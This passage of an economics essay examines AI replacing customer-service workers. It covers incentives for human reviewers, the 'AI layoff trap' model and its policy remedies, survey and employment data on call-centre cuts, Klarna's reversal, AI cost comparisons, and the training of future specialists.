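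In the model, the reviewer's effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking case is a plant. If obvious plants lower this belief from 5% to 4%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the reviewer can spot every plant before starting to read, effort on real cases falls to zero. Yin and colleagues found that their method still beat the alternatives when they reduced the belief by a fifth. However, their reviewers were simulations that followed the model's rules, so the result is weak evidence about people.

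The most convincing errors to plant are the AI's own past mistakes, but a good AI makes few. A shop with 400 refund requests a week needs 20 planted errors a week, or 1,040 a year, to equal 5% of its requests. An AI that errs once in 1,000 cases would make about 21 mistakes a year there. The shop would have to invent the rest or reuse the same ones, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that workers on online task platforms flag repeated test questions.

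Planted errors also direct reviewers' attention to mistakes the firm already knows about. If the shop plants wrong amounts and wrong policies, its reviewers will learn to check amounts and policies. They may not learn to ask why the courier recorded an undamaged parcel. Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers making a given effort are equally likely to catch planted and real errors, but there is no reason to expect this for a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

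### Making effort visible, or cheaper

The difficulty comes from effort that the firm can't observe, so the firm could pay reviewers for the parts of the work it can observe. Pilots have to read their checks aloud, and the shop's software could similarly record whether a reviewer opened the courier's file, though the reviewer might not read it.

Cachon's advice in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* includes making inspection faster and easier. In the running example, halving the cost of effort halves the reward the shop has to pay. That saving helps, but it is small compared with the tenfold increase in the reward when the AI becomes ten times better. Easier checking may also be no more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident,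 but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

A firm could also have a second AI do the review, since it needs no bonus and its effort is easy to count. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model that checked financial briefs by looking up figures one line at a time. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it looked up more lines if errors were common. But nine lookups covered every line and caught every planted error, so a firm could require all nine. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) objects that where a person is accountable for the result, someone must also verify the AI reviewer's work, so a human still does the final check.

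### Duty and liability

Many people do careful work without a bonus for it. Whether this keeps human checking effective depends on what they care about. A reviewer who hates to see a customer wrongly refused behaves as if the reward were larger. If letting an error through feels as bad as losing $50, effort is 0.5 when the AI errs once in 100 cases, but only 0.05 when it errs once in 1,000. This motive produces less effort as the AI improves, just as a cash reward does. But a reviewer who thinks it wrong to sign an unread file, whatever the odds of an error, will keep reading. The Wharton summary warns managers that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, which seems more plausible for the first kind of reviewer than for the second.

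Personal liability works like the fine. A reviewer who stands to lose $500 for each error that gets through has a reason to read even when errors are very rare, though they would want higher pay for taking the risk and might reject sound drafts to be safe. Liability that falls on the company makes a careful check worth more to the company, but the reviewer still gains almost nothing by reading the next draft.

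## Does competition push firms further than they would choose together?

When an online shop dismisses a first-line worker, the shop keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, but most of that lost spending would have gone to other businesses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, models the effect of this imbalance. In the model, competing firms automate more than is good for either their workers or their owners.

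The harm in the model is that demand falls because customers have less money to spend. AI in the model does every task as well as a person would, so none of the harm comes from mistakes or missing human checkpoints.

### What each firm gains and loses

A sector has N identical firms with the same number of tasks, and each firm chooses the share α of its tasks to automate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
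|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | The firm's saving on an automated task | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend in this sector | 0.5 |
| η | Share of the lost wage that a displaced worker recovers, from a new job or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending the sector loses for each automated task | 0.35 |
| k | How steeply the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises | 1 |

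Suppose the wage for a task is $30. AI does the task for $9, so the firm saves $21. The displaced worker recovers $9 of the wage and loses the other $21, half of which they would have spent at firms in this sector. The sector therefore loses $10.50 in sales. If ten firms share sales equally, the firm that automated the task loses only $1.05.

On these figures a firm would automate everything, but some tasks are harder to hand over than others. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs an extra kα. In the example, this cost rises from nothing for the first task to $30 for the last. The firm stops when the next task would bring no further gain, which happens when s − ℓ/N − kα = 0. Each firm therefore chooses:

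**α = (s − ℓ/N)/k**

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole of the lost spending, and the rate with the highest total profit would be:

**α = (s − ℓ)/k**

The gap between the two rates is **ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k**. These formulas hold when both rates lie between 0 and 1, which requires ℓ < s < k + ℓ/N. If s is below ℓ, the firms would do best as a group if they automated nothing. If s is above k + ℓ, they automate everything whether they choose separately or together, so there is no gap.

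The next table gives the results for the example. The owners' gain is relative to no automation and averaged over all of a firm's tasks.

| Number of firms | Share automated | Owners' gain per task | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $1.84 | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | $1.38 | 63% |
| 10 | 66.5% | $0.35 | 53% |
| Very many | Nearly 70% | Almost nothing | 51% |

A single firm chooses the jointly best rate of 35%, because it bears all the lost sales itself. With very many firms, lost sales and integration costs use up the owners' entire saving on wages, and workers lose about half their income.

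### Why foresight and promises fail

The owners in this model understand the trap, but knowing about it doesn't change their choice, because each firm does best at 66.5% automation whatever its rivals do. If one of the ten firms cuts its automation to 35% by itself, it loses $1.49 per task, because it gives up savings and recovers only a tenth of the spending it restores. If all ten did the same, each would gain $1.49 per task. Tsoukalas made this point in an interview for ČT24's *Svět padá do AI pasti, tvrdí ekonomové*, saying that a responsible chief executive who holds back pays higher wages and the customers become poorer anyway.

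If nine of the ten firms signed an agreement to limit automation and kept to it, they would automate 38.5% of their tasks, which is close to the best rate. However, each of the nine could then gain $1.18 per task by quietly going back to 66.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals can't easily observe how much a firm has automated, and that automation is hard to reverse, so any punishment would come too late. These arguments are informal, since the model has only one period. They seem weaker for a sector with two or three large firms that watch each other closely.

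AI that produces more per task than a person can widen the gap, because it lets a firm take sales from its rivals and so gives the firm another reason to automate. AI that is only cheaper raises the rate firms choose separately and the jointly best rate equally. Suppose AI produces 10% more than a person, and spending from outside sources equals the ten firms' combined wage bill. Each firm then automates about 77% of its tasks instead of 66.5%. The jointly best rate is still 35%, because no firm gains a larger share of sales when they all expand. The economists call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who runs to stay in the same place.

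### Six policies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against the rate that maximises the firms' total profit. The table shows the results of their formulas for the ten-firm example, where the gap is 31.5 percentage points without any policy.

| Policy | Version in the example | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Displaced workers recover 60% of their wage instead of 30% | 18 |
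| Universal basic income | Everyone receives the same payment | 31.5 |
| Tax on profits | Any rate below 100% | 31.5 |
| Worker share ownership | Workers receive all the profits | 28.6 |
| Bargaining | Five of the ten firms keep to an agreement | 17.5 for those five |
| Tax on each automated task | $9.45 per task | 0 |

A firm automates the next task if doing so would add to its profit. A basic income doesn't change that decision because it raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount. A profit tax doesn't change it either, since automation that adds to profit before tax still adds to it after tax. Giving workers shares helps a little because they spend some of the profits in the sector, but no firm would do it voluntarily for this reason, since it would get back about five cents in sales for each dollar it gave away.

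Bargaining between a firm and its own workers has a similar limit. Severance pay replaces some of the spending lost to layoffs, but the workers have no reason to bargain on behalf of the rival shops that lose sales.

The tax works because it charges the firm for damage it would otherwise ignore. The firm already bears $1.05 of the $10.50, and the tax adds the remaining $9.45. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Even a tax half as large would remove three quarters of the owners' loss, because the loss grows with the square of the gap. If AI also helps firms take sales from each other, the tax has to be higher.

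Taxing automated tasks would be difficult in practice. A tax office would need to count them, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records, and firms could move the work abroad. US tax law currently encourages automation, since Congress made software and equipment cheaper to buy in 2025.

The basic-income advocate Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, accepts the tax but rejects the conclusion about basic income. Santens would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. The model partly supports payments to displaced workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result doesn't cover every design of basic income, and in the model, money that goes only to displaced workers raises η, which narrows the gap. A four-day week at full pay is harder to assess because the model doesn't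 include working hours.

John Ganz, writing in the newsletter Unpopular Front, considers the tax far too mild. He argues that if competition forces firms into choices that damage all of them, society should coordinate investment directly. The model alone doesn't support that conclusion, because in the model a single tax is enough to correct the problem.

### Where does the money go?

The model's basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. In similar stories, this is the assumption economists have criticized most directly. Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* responds to a scenario of economic collapse that Citrini Research published a month before the model. Albrecht points out that every dollar of output is someone's income. If workers' share of national income falls from 56% to 46%, the difference goes to owners, who spend some of it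 and save the rest, which finances investment.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners' spending in an extension of their model. If owners spend half their profits in the sector, the ten firms automate 63.6% of their tasks instead of 66.5%, and the jointly best rate is still 35%. Owners' spending narrows the gap only slightly because each firm still receives just a fraction of the spending it creates. The extension doesn't cover investment or the income of the companies that sell the AI.

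Ownership could also matter because some workers own shares or have other savings. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a whole economy in which income from capital partly protects a low-skilled household from automation if the household has enough wealth. Most people who answer refund requests probably have little of this protection.

Investment may also raise demand long before layoffs reduce it. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) models firms that must retrain staff and reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Their spending raises demand and inflation at first, even when the technology replaces labour. US bank loans are consistent with this. From early 2023, credit for investment grew about 6% more for firms in industries supplying the AI build-out than for other borrowers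 at the same bank, although their interest rates rose by more. The trap could still appear after the boom, so strong demand today is little evidence for or against it.

A central bank could also respond by cutting interest rates. Gerard MacDonell, in a reply to the Citrini scenario on Finviz, notes that the Federal Reserve still has room to do so. If lower rates replaced all the lost spending, ℓ would in effect be zero and the gap would close. Displaced workers could still be much poorer, but replacing them would no longer shrink the market firms sell to.

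The claim that everyone loses also overlooks customers whose income comes from elsewhere. In the basic version of the model, a firm produces the same quantity however much it automates, so prices fall when customers spend less, and these customers get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out this gain because they add up only the money incomes of workers and owners. They acknowledge something similar for more productive AI, where their measure understates the benefit to consumers. Part of what they count as waste is therefore a transfer to customers.

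### One sector, identical firms, slow re-employment

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard the single sector as a cautious assumption, because in a real economy layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. The assumption may well be cautious about the total harm, but when losses fall on other industries, firms in the same industry have less to gain from restraint. People who answer refund requests spend very little of their pay at the shops that employ them. If they spend 2% of it there instead of 50%, the jointly best rate for the shops is 68.6%, and many competing shops would choose about 70%. The shops would gain almost nothing from an agreement, since the damage falls on landlords, supermarkets and everyone else. To deal with the problem, an agreement would have to cover most of the economy.

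Real firms also differ in size. A firm with 60% of the sector's sales bears 60% of the lost spending. With the example's figures, it would automate 49% of its tasks, while a firm with a tiny share would automate nearly 70%. The model predicts the most excess automation in industries with many small competitors, rather than at the dominant technology companies whose layoffs make the news.

The result depends mostly on how well displaced workers' new jobs pay. If workers recover their full wage, η is 1 and the gap between the competitive and jointly best automation rates disappears. If they earn 20% more than before, the jointly best rate rises to 80% but ten competing firms automate only 71%, so the right policy is to subsidize automation.

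The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, a16z, a venture capital firm that profits from AI, cites the spreadsheet as a precedent. After its introduction, the United States lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that workers displaced in past layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

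Both could be right, because the people hired as analysts may not be the bookkeepers who lost their jobs. Total demand depends on what all workers earn, and the losses of displaced workers alone don't show that. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo's finding that automation cut the wages of the groups it affected doesn't show it either, because they measured those wages relative to other groups.

Falling wages would slow automation by making people cheaper to keep. In the model, they reduce excess automation but eliminate it only when people earn little more than the AI costs.

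Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that displacement hasn't reached the scale at which the effect would show, and that they have identified a vulnerability rather than a crisis. They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits.

### Ordinary price competition

Profits could also fall simply because firms compete on price. If one shop automates its refunds and cuts its prices, its rivals may have to automate to keep their customers. This can happen without a fall in total demand, and customers benefit from the lower prices. A firm that loses sales to a cheaper rival is worse off, but economists don't usually treat that as a reason to stop the rival.

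RAND, a research organisation, simulated the effect on US taxes of a 10% employment shock from AI, according to Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026). When AI was cheap and competition made firms pass the savings on to customers, business tax receipts fell even if displaced workers found new jobs. The simulation covers extreme cases and doesn't show that firms are cutting prices now, but it suggests that profits could fall without the demand trap. Distinguishing between these two explanations for falling profits would require knowing whether customers had less money or were paying less for the same things.

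### Imitation

A firm may also automate because it fears falling behind its rivals. Ganz draws on the economist James Crotty, who called this "competitively coerced investment". A company may believe a technology is overhyped and still buy it, because not buying looks riskier once its rivals are spending billions.

In the demand trap model, a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so it would carry on even if they publicly promised to slow down. But a firm that imitates others acts on what they do or what it expects them to do. If the leading firms made such a promise, their imitators might slow down too.

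Most of the evidence that firms imitate each other's job cuts is commentary. After cutting Block's staff, Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The economist Claudia Sahm disagreed in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026), arguing that Block is unlike most of the tens of millions of US businesses and had other options. Neither statement shows that one company's cuts caused another's. Testing that would require comparing firms that were equally able to use AI but whose rivals had made different choices.

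### Pressure from investors

Executives may also want to show shareholders that spending on AI is saving money. Sutherland's *Are CEOs Using AI to a Build Demand Destruction Trap?* relays CNBC interviews with two chief executives. Alex Karp of Palantir wanted ten times the revenue with fewer staff. Bill McDermott of ServiceNow said his company's software lets businesses grow their cash flow without adding people. Both companies sell AI software, so these remarks are partly advertising.

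There is more evidence of pressure on the companies that sell AI. According to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers. The article also cites a *Financial Times* estimate that the company needs $600 billion in annual revenue to give investors a reasonable return. A seller with such targets has a strong reason to promote products that replace people. But these figures are not evidence that an online shop's shareholders are demanding that it dismiss its reviewers.

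Some announced "AI layoffs" had other causes. In Gies College of Business' *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (2026), Robert Brunner argues that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting this. He quotes an executive who told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI gave "air cover" for the cuts. Mishra's *Top Economist Says AI Has Become 'Convenient Excuse' To Mask Traditional Layoffs* (2026) reports that the economist Justin Wolfers also called AI a convenient excuse and said very few current layoffs came from it. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm quoted in Planet Earth and Beyond's *Our AI Fears Have Been Confirmed*, found no sign that AI was replacing workers on a significant scale.

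Estimates on the other side are imprecise. A December commentary in Fortune (2025) said automation had "influenced" probably more than 150,000 job losses, which could include layoffs in which AI played only a small part. AI has improved a great deal since Wolfers spoke in February 2026, so his judgement may no longer hold.

If an executive blames layoffs on AI when the real cause is over-hiring, they presumably expect investors to prefer that explanation. This is weak, indirect evidence of investor pressure, and it points to a problem the model leaves out. A company that cuts reviewers to look efficient may not have automated their work at all. In that case nobody does the work, and a tax on automated tasks would not apply.

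### Does the argument extend to risk?

The demand trap is not about unsafe automation, but one can make a similar argument about risks that fall on others. Suppose each automated task causes an expected harm h, and the firm pays only a share b of it, through lawsuits, refunds or lost customers. The firm would choose a rate of (s − bh)/k, while the best rate for everyone affected would be (s − h)/k. If h is 0.35 and the firm pays a tenth of it, the firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, just as each of the ten competitors did.

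The number of firms may not matter here, because a monopolist that bears all the lost demand in its sector can still push the cost of wrongly refused refunds onto customers who have nowhere else to go. If every dismissed reviewer found a better job the next day, that would solve the demand problem, but customers would still be wrongly refused refunds. Where a machine makes fewer harmful mistakes than a person, firms that don't receive the full benefit will instead automate too little.

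Competition can worsen the risk in the same way that productive AI widens the demand gap. When rival shops all drop a human checkpoint to answer faster, their gains in customers cancel out, but the extra risk remains.

However, assuming a constant harm per task is probably too simple. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which tasks depend heavily on one another. Making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1% in the model, while making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68%. The gap depends on the model's assumptions, but where tasks are linked like this, the harm from one firm's failure depends on how many others rely on its work.

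The remedy would also have to be different. A tax of $9.45 on every automated task charges a shop the same amount for looking up an order number as for refusing a valid claim that no person has read. The charge would reduce the risk only if it depended on the harm, as it does when the shop must compensate the customer.

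## How far has replacement gone in customer service?

The best-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), looked at a large business-software company that kept its staff. It used data on 5,172 support workers, most of whom worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American firms by chat. From autumn 2020 the company gave many of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could send, edit or ignore.

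The company could train only a few people at a time, so workers on the same team got the assistant in different months. This let the researchers compare each worker's progress with that of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing, and the share of their customers' problems they resolved fell slightly. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience did as well as those who had more than six months' experience but no assistant. The assistant also reduced how often customers asked for a manager.

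The assistant's training probably explains this pattern. Its developers trained it on the company's own support chats and flagged the top performers, so that it could pass their methods on to everyone else. The best workers already used those methods, so they had little to learn from it. But a system trained on people's work might later do that work without them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised this possibility, but their study of one firm couldn't show whether it would happen.

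On Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, customers with a refund or delivery problem talk to a chatbot first and then, if necessary, to a person. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba gave randomly selected workers an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution. Chats became shorter and customers' ratings rose, but customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before. Ratings could therefore mislead a firm that uses them to decide whether AI is ready to work alone. When the workers with the best ratings used the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers came back.

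### What companies have cut

By 2026 many companies were letting AI answer customers without a support worker involved. A Bloomberg investigation in July collected the largest set of cases. The Los Angeles Times ran it as *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over*.

| Company | Reported change in support staff | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, including contractors | AI saves about $750 million a year in support costs |
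| Brink's Home | From about 800 to 400 | Mostly people who left and weren't replaced, and some transfers |
| Uber | Down 10% | Part of an effort to "embrace artificial intelligence" |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Hundreds fewer people on chat support, many of them contractors near Johannesburg | More than 140 new roles at Australian call centres in six months |
| Hyatt | Down 30% in 2025 among in-house staff for the Americas | Unrelated to AI |

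The Brink's figures are firmer than those for Microsoft and Commonwealth Bank, because a Brink's executive gave them on the record, while the others come from people Bloomberg did not name. Moon (2026) reported Uber's recent cut on 23 July in *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*. Hyatt denies that AI caused its layoffs, although the head of its AI operation told Bloomberg that cutting costs was "clearly a driver" of automating simple requests.

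Salesforce made one of the largest cuts. According to Customer Experience Dive, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that its support workforce had fallen from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and he credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so the credit he gives to AI is less reliable than the headcount.

Companies that sell these systems describe them differently to different audiences. Tony Bates, head of the call-centre software company Genesys, wrote in a Fortune commentary that AI's effect "looks less like replacement and more like redistribution" (Bates, 2026, *Genesys CEO*). Salespeople at several technology companies told Bloomberg they routinely pitch such tools as a way to lower labour costs. The sales pitch is probably better evidence of why firms buy the software, since the buyer has to justify the expense.

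### Why surveys show so little

Surveys of managers suggest that cuts on this scale are unusual. The consultancy Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported in November that the figure was 21% in a newer Gartner survey of 275 leaders. Firms that had made cuts had lost an average of 16.7% of their workforce over 18 months. If all the firms surveyed were the same size, their combined workforce would have fallen by about 3.5%.

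AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, so the near-identical results are surprising. But the samples are too small to rule out a rise of several percentage points.

The surveys also count companies, not jobs. If one company has 10,000 support workers, 99 others have 100 each, and only the largest cuts its support staff, by 20%, then 1% of managers report a cut but about 10% of the jobs are gone. Bloomberg's cases are mostly very large companies, which have the most to gain from automating a common request.

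Many of the people who lose work are not on the company's payroll. When Commonwealth Bank needed fewer chat workers, it reduced its contract with Nutun, a South African outsourcing company. A manager at the bank might not count that as a cut in staff. 1-800Accountant, an American tax service, expects to spend half as much on outsourced staff next year and says it will use the savings to hire more accountants. Its own headcount could rise while call-centre workers overseas lose their jobs.

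A firm can also shrink without dismissing anyone. In further results published in April, apparently from the same 2025 survey, Gartner (2026) found that 63% of leaders were gradually reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left. That is three times the share who said they had cut staff because of AI. The shares may differ because some leaders had only just started, and others may not count an unfilled vacancy as a cut. In the November results, 45% reported a hiring freeze and 20% reported forced reductions.

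Hiring freezes reduce staff quickly in this industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of call-centre workers leave each year. At that rate, a firm that stopped hiring would lose a sixth of its staff in about ten weeks and half in nine months. It would probably take longer in practice, because the workers who remain have already stayed longer than most. Still, Brink's could have halved its workforce without a large layoff.

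Growing demand can also hide replacement. In the October 2025 survey, 55% of leaders had stable staffing and more customers to serve. If requests grow by half and AI resolves a third of them, the number that reach a person stays the same. Nobody loses a job, but the company doesn't hire the people it would otherwise have needed.

### Are there fewer call-centre jobs?

Worldwide employment data avoid some of these problems. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimated in October 2026 that there were 5.3% fewer call-centre workers than at the peak in December 2023. Headcount fell year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls in data going back to 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

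The decline began after AI chatbots spread, but that doesn't prove they caused it. In a February release, Gartner analyst Kathy Ross attributed most recent cuts to wider economic conditions as well as automation (Gartner, 2026). But a general slump should have affected other office work too, and Revelio found that in middle-income countries such work kept growing after ChatGPT appeared, while call centres stalled or shrank.

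In the Philippines, however, call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Rogelberg reports these figures in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, citing an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Slok argues that cheaper service leads companies to buy more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

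The two sets of figures are compatible, because a company that replaces 100 workers in Ohio with AI and 40 new hires in Manila raises employment in the Philippines but lowers it worldwide. Slok's employment figures also stop in 2025. He points out that unemployment in the Philippines and India was still falling in 2026, but a national unemployment rate is a poor measure of employment in one industry.

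The evidence so far suggests that total employment in customer service has fallen modestly, though some big companies have made much larger cuts. It doesn't support claims that AI has already replaced most call-centre workers or that AI only helps them.

### What did Klarna reverse?

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the usual example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI, which supplied the model, said the chatbot managed refunds and returns and matched human agents on customer satisfaction.

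In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. But the change was small. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the interview, the new recruitment scheme had two workers. Klarna hoped that people like them would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it used through outside companies. Klarna had therefore never run its customer service without people, and the plan was mainly to change who supplied them.

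In the same interview, Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's own workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. Twelve days later he clarified his remarks, which March (2025) covered for the trade site CX Today in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. By November the AI was doing the work of 853 people, by Klarna's count, and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Siemiatkowski also said he did not "believe that hiring is the right approach at this point in time" (Observer, *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report*, 2025). Klarna changed its mind about offering customers a person, but it came to rely more on AI.

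Commonwealth Bank's new roles are also hard to count as a reversal. They are in Australia, while many of the people who lost chat work were contractors in South Africa. Bloomberg doesn't report whether the new staff do the same job.

Some other firms did rehire. In the November 2026 survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired people after earlier reductions, and another 11% planned to within 18 months. Ross attributes the rehiring to firms cutting staff because of what they expected AI to do, before it had done it. The remaining workers then couldn't handle the cases the AI failed to resolve. That fits another Gartner finding, quoted by Customer Experience Dive, that only 11% of leaders thought their most mature generative AI investment had fully met its main objective.

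If all the firms that rehired were among the 21% that had cut staff because of AI, a third of that 21% have reversed at least some of their cuts. But the question, as reported, was about earlier reductions in general. It also didn't measure how many people came back, so a company that cut 100 jobs and refilled five would count as having rehired.

Gartner predicted in February that half of the companies that blamed AI for cuts would rehire by 2027, and it regards the November figures as early support. Rehiring under "different job titles" counts, which makes the prediction easier to satisfy. Gartner (2025) had earlier forecast that half of the organisations expecting large cuts would abandon those plans by 2027. In an accompanying poll, 95% of leaders planned to keep human agents, but a company can keep some agents and still dismiss most of them. Gartner sells advice to these leaders. Its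 surveys are useful evidence of what they have done, but its forecasts are much weaker evidence.

### Will AI stay cheaper than a person?

Rehiring would become more attractive if AI became more expensive. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case, more than many offshore workers cost per case. Gartner expects data centres to become more expensive, AI companies to stop selling below cost, and customers to bring the AI more complex problems that need more computing.

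The online shop happens to pay a worker the same $3 to answer a refund request by hand, at $30 an hour and six minutes a request. AI is worth using only at a lower price than that, because it mostly resolves the easy cases.

Suppose two-thirds of requests are easy and take a person three minutes, and the rest are hard and take 12. The average is still six minutes. If the AI resolves all the easy requests and none of the hard ones, each case it resolves saves the shop three minutes of work, or $1.50. At $3 per resolved case, the shop would lose money by using AI. If an offshore worker costs $10 an hour, the AI has to cost less than 50 cents per easy case to save money.

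Brink's figures suggest this effect is real. AI reduced the company's call volume by about two-thirds, but its staff fell by only half, so each remaining worker handles about two-thirds as many calls as before. The calls that still reach a person are probably longer, though the company may also have had more staff than it needed.

Klarna's early figures give a rough idea of the margin at a real company. Its AI assistant had 2.3 million conversations in the first month, and Klarna expected a financial improvement of $40 million. If that was for a full year at the same volume, the expected gain was about $1.45 per conversation. If the AI had cost that much more per conversation to run, there would have been no gain.

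However, an average above $3 wouldn't necessarily make AI a bad purchase. One reason Gartner gives for the higher cost is that AI will take on harder cases. If it resolves a dispute that would take a specialist half an hour, the shop saves $15. The average cost per case could then rise because AI is replacing more skilled people, while simple questions stay cheap to answer. Gartner's announcement doesn't calculate how much of the increase comes from harder cases.

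The model is only part of the cost of using AI in customer service. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* also counts the software that coordinates the AI's work, the controls on what it may do, and the systems that find the right documents for it. Large companies can spread these costs over millions of cases, which is another reason to expect more replacement there. MacTech (2026) reports another Gartner forecast, that more than half of customer service organisations will double their technology spending by 2028 without an equal cut in staff.

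AI will probably remain cheaper than local workers for simple requests in high-wage countries, but its cost is much closer to that of offshore workers. Rogelberg reports that call-centre workers in the Philippines earn roughly $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of $2,866 in the United States. A company that has already given up its outsourcing contracts would also be in a weak position if its AI supplier raised prices.

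### Who leaves the refund desk first?

Suppose the online shop raises the chatbot's refund limit from $50 to $250. The chatbot then settles 360 of the 400 requests a week that used to go to a person. Those 360 requests took six minutes each, or 36 hours a week, so the shop needs one fewer first-line worker. If the shop uses a contractor for nights or busy seasons, that contract is the easiest to end.

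Companies are automating simple customer questions first. In TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers*, Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gives returns, exchanges and refunds as examples of the questions AI is taking over. She expects retail and hospitality to lose more support jobs than banking, insurance or utilities, which need more specialised knowledge. The first jobs to go are therefore often the worst paid, even though cutting each one saves the company less. Some managers also want to automate first-line work because people keep quitting it, according to TechTarget's *AI should remove friction, not agents, from contact centers*.

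The specialist and the supervisor stay for now, since someone still has to phone the courier and approve the largest refunds. The shop may also need someone to keep the AI's instructions up to date. When the warehouse ships a badly packed batch, that person has to change the refund rules the same day, before the chatbot rejects dozens of valid claims. In Gartner's October 2025 survey, 42% of organisations were hiring for specialised AI roles. Forrester expects AI to remove more jobs than these roles add.

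The AI, instead of a first-line worker, now also has to notice when a photograph and a courier's record disagree, and escalate the case. If it doesn't, a customer who is owed $200 may never reach anyone who could find out what happened.

The cases that do reach a person are harder, and the customers are often already annoyed. Bates describes customers who explain a problem to an AI, get transferred to a person and have to explain it again. He also writes that being unable to reach a person is among the main frustrations that drive customers away, so companies have a commercial reason to keep some staff even without a legal duty. In a Genesys survey that TechTarget reports, 84% of consumers said they would give an AI agent at most three attempts to solve a problem.

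### Where will the next specialists come from?

The specialist at the shop learned to judge difficult refunds by handling hundreds of ordinary ones. Leggett expects call centres to have trouble training specialists this way once the entry-level jobs have gone, though the problem may take a few years to show.

A larger shop might have 40 first-line workers and eight specialists. Two specialists leave each year, and the shop promotes experienced first-line workers to replace them. It then stops hiring first-line staff because AI can answer the simple requests. If 60% of the first-line workers leave each year, 16 remain after one year, six after two years and two or three after three. At first the shop has a much lower wage bill and can still fill its specialist jobs, so its service looks as good as ever, but by the fourth year it has almost nobody left to promote.

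A company that stops training its own specialists could hire them from other companies, but only while some of those companies still train beginners. Each company saves money by leaving the training to its rivals, and if they all do so, there are fewer specialists to hire.

First-line work has not reliably led to better jobs. Revelio found that among workers in middle-income countries who moved on from call centres, only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. But a company needs only a few specialists, so first-line work can still supply enough of them even if few people move up.

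AI could also make training faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the assistant stopped working, people who had used it were still more productive than before they had it. The effect was larger for those who had followed its suggestions closely. The workers seem to have learned from the assistant, so a company that needs fewer beginners might be able to turn each one into a specialist sooner.

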